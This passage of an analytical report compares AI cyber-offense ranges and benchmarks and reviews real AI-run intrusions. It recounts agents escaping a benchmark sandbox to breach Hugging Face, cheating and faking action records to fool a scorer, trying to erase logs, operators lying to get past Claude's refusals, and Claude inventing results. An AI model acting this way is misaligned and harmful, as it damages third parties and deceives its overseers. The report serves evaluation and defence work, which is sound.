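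With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate on this network could be as low as about 74%. The bigger uncertainty is how the models would do on other networks, because all 23 successes came from this one, and a single oversight in its design could have helped every run.

AISI did find one such oversight, a mistake in a router's settings that let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the company's outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the test therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". The mistake probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. But because of it, nobody knows whether either Astra model could have got in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans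 to test one starting position outside the network and one inside it.

Other conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking requests. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the security updates released since September. The network had no real users or cloud services and no security team.

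Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without help.

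Irregular reached a seemingly different conclusion, that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest group. The two findings may be compatible, because many of Irregular's challenges involve a particular piece of software or hardware, while an intruder on a company network can choose among many services and needs only one chain of weaknesses that leads to the target.

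The absence of a security team matters because Astra averaged only 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, so it might well have set off alarms that a team would have investigated. How much that would have helped depends on how quickly the team responded. A 15.4-hour run that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, so the intruder would already have control by the time a firm read its alerts on Monday.

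### Where the tests begin and end

The table compares the five main tests. The phases for Zero Energy follow from its objective and starting point, and those for MHBench come from the ATT&CK labels Missotten and colleagues gave it. In *Frontier LLMs Now Autonomously Breach Corporate Networks in AISI Cyber Tests*, Bansal describes The Last Ones as a data-extraction simulation.

| Test | Starting point | Phases exercised | Finishing condition |
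|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench | Before the first foothold, in at least some networks | Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Discovery, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Collection, Exfiltration | Reaching the target assets |
| AgentCyberRange, internal networks | The address of an entry machine | Discovery, Privilege Escalation, use of found credentials, Lateral Movement, some Persistence and evasion | No single finish: the score counts compromised machines |
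| CyScenarioBench | Varies by scenario | Reconnaissance, deception of simulated employees, Lateral Movement | The objective of each private scenario |
| The Last Ones | Access to the network | 32 steps modelled on a company intrusion | Extracting data |
| Zero Energy | Access to the network, without an account | Discovery, exploitation, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Privilege Escalation | Recovering an administrator's password hash |

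There is little evidence on exfiltration. MHBench and The Last Ones come closest to testing it within a longer attack, but the 37 successes on MHBench are target assets reached, and an intruder who reaches data still has to get it out. A stricter test would place the target data among thousands of worthless files, have someone monitor the outgoing traffic, and score only data that arrived at an outside server.

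Zero Energy ends earlier, before any data is taken. The models recovered a password hash, a scrambled form of a password that the computer stores, and this gave them control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Copying files after that would probably be easy compared with what they had already done. For a thief in a hurry, leaving out the theft therefore matters less than assuming the attacker is already inside and leaving out a security team. A spy would still have difficult work to do to find the right revision of one pump drawing and take it without the firm ever knowing.

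Apart from AgentCyberRange, where machines restart, these tests do little to measure whether an agent can keep its access. The four tests with published finishing conditions don't require an agent to keep its access after reaching the objective. Zero Energy's median run times were up to a couple of days, which is long for an AI evaluation but far shorter than the months a spy may stay.

CyScenarioBench is the only one of the five known to include simulated employees. Irregular gave them different communication styles and levels of security awareness, based on research into how people respond to deception. In some scenarios, the model has to find login details in simulated recordings of meetings. In others, it may have to keep up a false story over several exchanges, under more than one identity. Monitoring tools respond to its actions. Irregular builds the scenarios from real incidents and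 keeps them private, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

As described, this covers more of an intrusion than Zero Energy does, though the employees are simulated. Irregular acknowledges that its measurement of how errors build up over a long run is still coarse, and it publishes only overall results. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. These figures don't show whether Astra was better than Sol at deceiving employees, moving between machines, or recovering from its own mistakes.

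Better evasion probably wasn't the reason, since the two models had almost the same evasion score on Irregular's short challenges. Either the scenarios depend little on evasion, or Astra improved enough in other areas to do better without it.

### Whether CTF scores predict range results

Comparisons between short tasks and ranges are most reliable when one tester ran the same tasks on several models. AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and web exploitation. Digital Watch gives four models' scores on the expert-level tasks. The table also includes Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

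| Model | Short tasks | Multi-stage tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI expert level: 71.4% | The Last Ones: 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI expert level: 68.6% | The Last Ones: 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | AISI expert level: 52.4% | The Last Ones: no completion before GPT-5.5's |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI expert level: 48.6% | The Last Ones: no completion before GPT-5.5's |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular exploitation: 100%; network attacks: 100% | CyScenarioBench: 59%; Zero Energy: 11 of 11 |
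| GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular exploitation: 85%; network attacks: 94% | CyScenarioBench: 27%; Zero Energy: none |

Large differences in short-task scores seem to carry over to The Last Ones, a multi-phase range. The two models that scored near 70% on AISI's short tasks completed the range, and the two near 50% had not done so when GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish it. This comparison assumes that AISI ran the weaker two on the range, which it may not have done.

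A small lead on short tasks doesn't reliably predict a lead on the range. GPT-5.5 scored less than three points higher than Mythos Preview on the short tasks, but completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, against 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Neither gap is convincing. Even the range difference is one that equally good models would show by chance about 17% of the time. The Mythos Preview result also comes from a later round of testing than AISI's first evaluation of the model. The reversal shows little except that such a small lead on a CTF suite can't establish which model is better at intrusion.

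GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have the two highest short-task scores, and Astra scored higher than Sol on every test. The short tasks greatly understate the difference between them, because Sol already averaged 94% on the network challenges and Astra could score at most six points higher. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average was more than double Sol's. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded.

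This is partly what we'd expect when many steps all have to succeed. If a scenario had ten independent, equally hard steps, raising the success rate at each step from about 88% to 95% would raise the completion rate from 27% to 59%.

Astra's lead over Sol on Irregular's tests against real products suggests that Astra had also improved at exploitation in ways that the short challenges were too easy to show. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did much better than Sol.

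This makes Zero Energy harder to interpret. The range required new techniques against well-protected services, so Sol may have failed because it couldn't get past one of them, even though it might have been able to coordinate the remaining phases. If so, the range mostly measured exploitation harder than the hardest CTF tasks require, and the results are weaker evidence about whether skills from separate phases combine than a network-wide attack would suggest.

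OpenAI classifies a model as Critical for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September, and the evidence it described was almost entirely about exploits. AISI's multi-stage result followed three months later. In this case, exceptional exploitation scores came before success on a whole network, though the network test assumed the attacker had already gained entry and nobody was watching.

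Testers could separate the two explanations by giving Sol the exploits that Astra discovered in Zero Energy and running the range again. If Sol then reached the administrator's hash, exploitation would have been the skill it lacked. If it still failed to get from the corporate systems to the research systems, the difference would be in planning, memory or the ability to use one discovery in the next step. It would be equally useful to start Astra from the same position against a security team that changes passwords and closes routes while it works.

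## Intrusions that AI systems carried out, phase by phase

Unlike in the Zero Energy range, an attacker targeting a real company has to get in first, and the company has staff and defenders. Intrusions that AI systems have carried out can therefore fill some of the gaps that tests leave. Like case reports in medicine, they can show that something is possible but not how often it would happen. For each phase, it is useful to record whether the AI did it, a person did it, or it wasn't needed.

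### What attackers ask AI for

The largest collection of real cases is Google's catalogue of over 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, from more than 20 countries. Rodriguez and colleagues give examples for each stage of the kill chain, many of them from phases that CTF tasks omit. Attackers wanted help silently installing an email plug-in, reading a computer's event log remotely, finding sensitive documents in large collections, and automating the theft of messages from compromised Gmail accounts. Earlier in the chain, they asked about target organisations' staff and wanted more persuasive emails for business fraud.

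The examples are requests for help, which don't show that a phase was completed. They leave out whether the model refused, whether its answer worked, and whether the attacker used it. Some are questions that any administrator might ask, such as one about character-encoding problems in a file-sharing program. The catalogue is good evidence of where attackers wanted help up to early 2025, but it provides very little evidence of what an AI system can do inside somebody's network.

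### An espionage campaign with human approval

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the AI did most of the work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

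The operators entered a target, and software they had built split the attack into small technical tasks for copies of Claude. The software also tracked progress and moved the work from one phase to the next. Incalmo's extra layer also gave models this kind of help on MHBench. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators falsely claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic doesn't describe any deception of people at the targeted organizations.

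Human operators had to approve three steps: moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials to reach other systems, and the final choice of data to take. These approvals took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, breaking in and exploring the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review.

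Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of its activity. This share doesn't measure who made the important decisions. In the pump case, an operator who named the firm, approved the break-in and chose which drawings to keep might do 5% of the work and still decide everything the intelligence service cares about. We also can't infer from the approvals that Claude would have failed without them, because a careful intelligence service would probably want a person to approve risky steps even if the model's judgement were excellent.

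The operators still had to check every claimed result, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A real network has no equivalent of a CTF task's scorer, which catches this kind of error at once because an invented flag doesn't match.

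Claude worked with the least supervision after the break-in, on phases that CTF tasks mostly leave out. Anthropic found the most autonomy in data collection, where Claude searched databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by its value to the spies. In one example it also created a backdoor account, and the group seems to have passed lasting access to other teams. Anthropic doesn't say how well Claude chose the information, so the low supervision doesn't show that it did the work well.

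If a handful means three to six, the group succeeded against 10% to 20% of its targets. Anthropic doesn't say where the other attempts stopped, so we can't tell from this case how much the omitted phases held the group back. If most of the failed attempts never got past the first break-in, exploitation was the bottleneck and better CTF skills would have helped a lot, but if they got in and then failed, the later phases were the problem.

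A few months earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic had found a data-extortion operation that it calls "vibe hacking". The intrusions began through compromised VPNs, which let staff reach a company's network from outside. Extortion, unlike spying, has a final step in which the attacker must get the victim to pay. But people remained closely involved in directing the operation, so it doesn't show that an AI system could manage that step alone.

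### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, states that no human directed the attack.

The agents were supposed to be solving ExploitGym, the benchmark in which they must produce a working attack on a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them from 7 July, with its filters against hacking switched off. Each was meant to run in isolation. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that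 OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited with the flaw the agent has to use. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages on an internal service, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

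According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied them with software. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The next day, agents used flaws in the way Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, first to read internal files and then to run their own code on a server. Within another 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. In total, they ran code on 41 production servers, collected credentials for the company's VPN, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories.

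Getting in took skill, although David Mytton, the chief executive of a security company, points out in SC Media that, according to Hugging Face, a capable human could have found the same flaws. He says the agents differed from a human in their endurance, because they kept going for days even though most of their actions led nowhere.

The agents also did a lot of work after they got in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's daily counts, which total about 17,600 recovered actions. The agents spent the last two days on the internal network, source code, exfiltration, persistence and clean-up, and those days account for 29% of the actions. Adding 11 July, when the agents broke in and started to spread, brings the share to 72%. In the CTF runs that Milner and colleagues examined, less than 2% of steps came after exploitation. The two counts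 use different units, and whole days separate the phases only crudely, but the gap is probably too large to be an artefact of the counting.

For command and control, the agents put a small program on the compromised servers. Every five seconds it checked a public dataset on Hugging Face for new commands, and it uploaded the results there. The agents also launched attacks from somebody else's exposed application and stored files in an account on another company's platform. So they did their own Resource Development, a tactic that benchmarks hardly cover.

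The Hugging Face intrusion shows less about persistence, because the agents were inside for only about two and a half days. A better example comes from OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stolen signing key and code left by earlier agents. They used these to make themselves new administrator credentials, which worked because nobody had replaced the key in the six days since the theft. OpenAI notes that they didn't need to keep a program running on the target, since they could generate new credentials whenever they wanted. This method wouldn't count as a success in most CyberPersistBench tasks, which require a program to survive.

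The agents mostly didn't use social engineering, though they had the opportunity. One found working email credentials and considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It consulted the other agents first and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed the email as social engineering. The agents were not consistent in this restraint, since one that wanted access to a restricted dataset picked the stolen account that looked most established, and another gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. Mythos 5 showed much less restraint in AISI's tests the same month.

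### What the agents were after

The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report also says that agents expected Hugging Face to host solutions relevant to their tasks.

METR thinks most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automatic scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag they hadn't obtained by exploiting the intended flaw. They hoped records of other runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show them how to fool the scorer.

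METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These motives overlapped, with 97 of the agents showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. METR didn't check the classifications in detail, but its account still seems the better one because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution to find.

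The attack achieved neither of its aims. According to iTnews, the Cloud Security Alliance found that the agents took partial answers to CyberGym, a related benchmark, instead of the ExploitGym answers they needed. The agents also didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were worried about, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first day.

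This was a failure at actions on objectives, but it's hard to say how much of it was due to bad judgement. The agents' belief about the scorer was reasonable given what they had read. Many of them, including all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators, had also stopped running by early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. METR says it doesn't know whether they would otherwise have succeeded. Still, 700 agents spent days breaking into a company that had little they could use.

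### Who did what

The table leaves out the extortion case because Anthropic's November report doesn't divide that work by phase.

| Phase | GTG-1002, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People | AI |
| Resource Development | People built the software around the model | AI took over outside accounts and an application |
| Reconnaissance | AI | AI |
| Deceiving the target's staff | Not reported | AI considered it and mostly held back |
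| Initial Access | AI, after a person approved | AI |
| Privilege Escalation | AI | AI |
| Persistence | AI created a backdoor account, and people probably passed access to other teams | AI, for a few days |
| Lateral Movement | AI, after a person approved the use of stolen credentials | AI |
| Command and Control | People built the channels and AI used them | AI |
| Avoiding detection | No attempt reported | AI got round some automatic checks but was otherwise careless |
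| Collection and Exfiltration | AI, after a person approved what to take | AI |
| Actions on objectives | AI sorted the stolen data for people to use | AI tried and failed |

The intrusion in the right-hand column is the closest on record to a whole campaign by AI. It doesn't quite demonstrate end-to-end campaign capability, because the agents didn't achieve their aim. They also had resources few attackers could match, since OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them at once and paid for them all. A criminal with one agent and a modest budget might not have found the same route.

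In the GTG-1002 column, people filled in for the model at a few points, which supports the argument from division of labour. A year later, the agents passed the same points without seeking approval. This suggests that human approval wasn't technically necessary, at least for the newer models, although a person reviewing the Hugging Face attack halfway through might have questioned its purpose.

### Whether the agents could have been quieter

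Nearly 700 heads of corporate security contributed to the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem. According to iTnews, they found the break-in technically brilliant but the agents' operational security poor. The agents kept repeating actions that had already succeeded, most likely because parallel copies lost track of one another's work. They mixed skilled technical moves with malformed commands and filled logs with incoherent text. They also left encryption keys behind and revealed their assignment by scattering the benchmark's terms through search logs.

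The keys mattered because the agents had encrypted many of their commands. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it deciphered most of them. With help from an open AI model, the company did the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The post-mortem also says that running command and control through Hugging Face's own infrastructure was clumsy and that no human would have done it. This criticism is less convincing, because a server that contacts its own company's website probably attracts less attention than one that contacts an unknown machine, and the agents didn't have to rent infrastructure.

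The agents may still have been able to hide. Their instructions were about a benchmark and, as far as METR's account shows, didn't mention staying unnoticed. *StealthBench* found that agents are often careless when nobody asks for stealth. METR also found that these agents reasoned very frequently about getting past automatic security checks, which stood in their way, and only rarely about hiding from people. For instance, one agent planned to disguise a stolen credential after a scanner rejected the file containing it.

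The best evidence that the agents had some ability to conceal their actions comes from their efforts to fool the scorer. They thought the scorer would read the record of their actions, so they developed a way to make the record show one command while the system ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contain such falsified entries, all of them small tests. The technique is difficult, and several agents seem to have crashed themselves while attempting it.

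Other mistakes look more like inability. The agents wasted their own time by repeating finished work and sending malformed commands, so an instruction to be discreet probably wouldn't have stopped either mistake. They also tried hard to erase earlier entries from their records, but METR found no case in which they succeeded. I think the evidence is mixed, and that telling the agents to be discreet would have prevented only some of their mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that future attacks may be tidier as models and their software improve, or when experienced people direct them.

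The agents' carelessness also hurt them surprisingly little, because noisy activity gives an intruder away only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to network scanning by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced the scanning to its source and advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

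Cleaning up after the agents was expensive. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that they had spread code from the benchmark across the company's systems, and that defenders struggled to tell this code from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The defenders rebuilt any system they were unsure about.

### Which cases become public

We hear about an AI-run intrusion only if somebody notices it, recognises that an AI was behind it and reports it. People are more likely to notice clumsy intrusions and recognise them as the work of an AI. Hugging Face's defenders became convinced that they were dealing with autonomous agents partly because the agents behaved oddly. Defenders might have mistaken a more careful agent for a human intruder and reported it as one. Public cases therefore probably make AI intruders look worse at operational security than they are.

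Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's own service, where its sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A group running an open model on its own computers would have avoided that risk. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so its reports can't show how common such groups are.

The number of known cases is growing. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed, within about a month, that prototype agents had breached real organisations during tests. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a library of malware research, links to a September 2026 misuse report by Anthropic and lists 37 group labels for it. Some of those groups may not have broken into anything, but the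 few cases with a detailed public account are clearly a small and unusual selection.

Developers are also the main source of information about what their own models did. Nearly everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which had reasons to play the case down, since its product did the damage, and to play it up, since it argues in the same report that Claude is crucial for defence. OpenAI decided which dates METR could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

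METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. Hugging Face's reconstruction is a useful check because the company matched the agents' logs against its own platform's records. The reconstruction is much better evidence for the sequence of the break-in than for the agents' goals.
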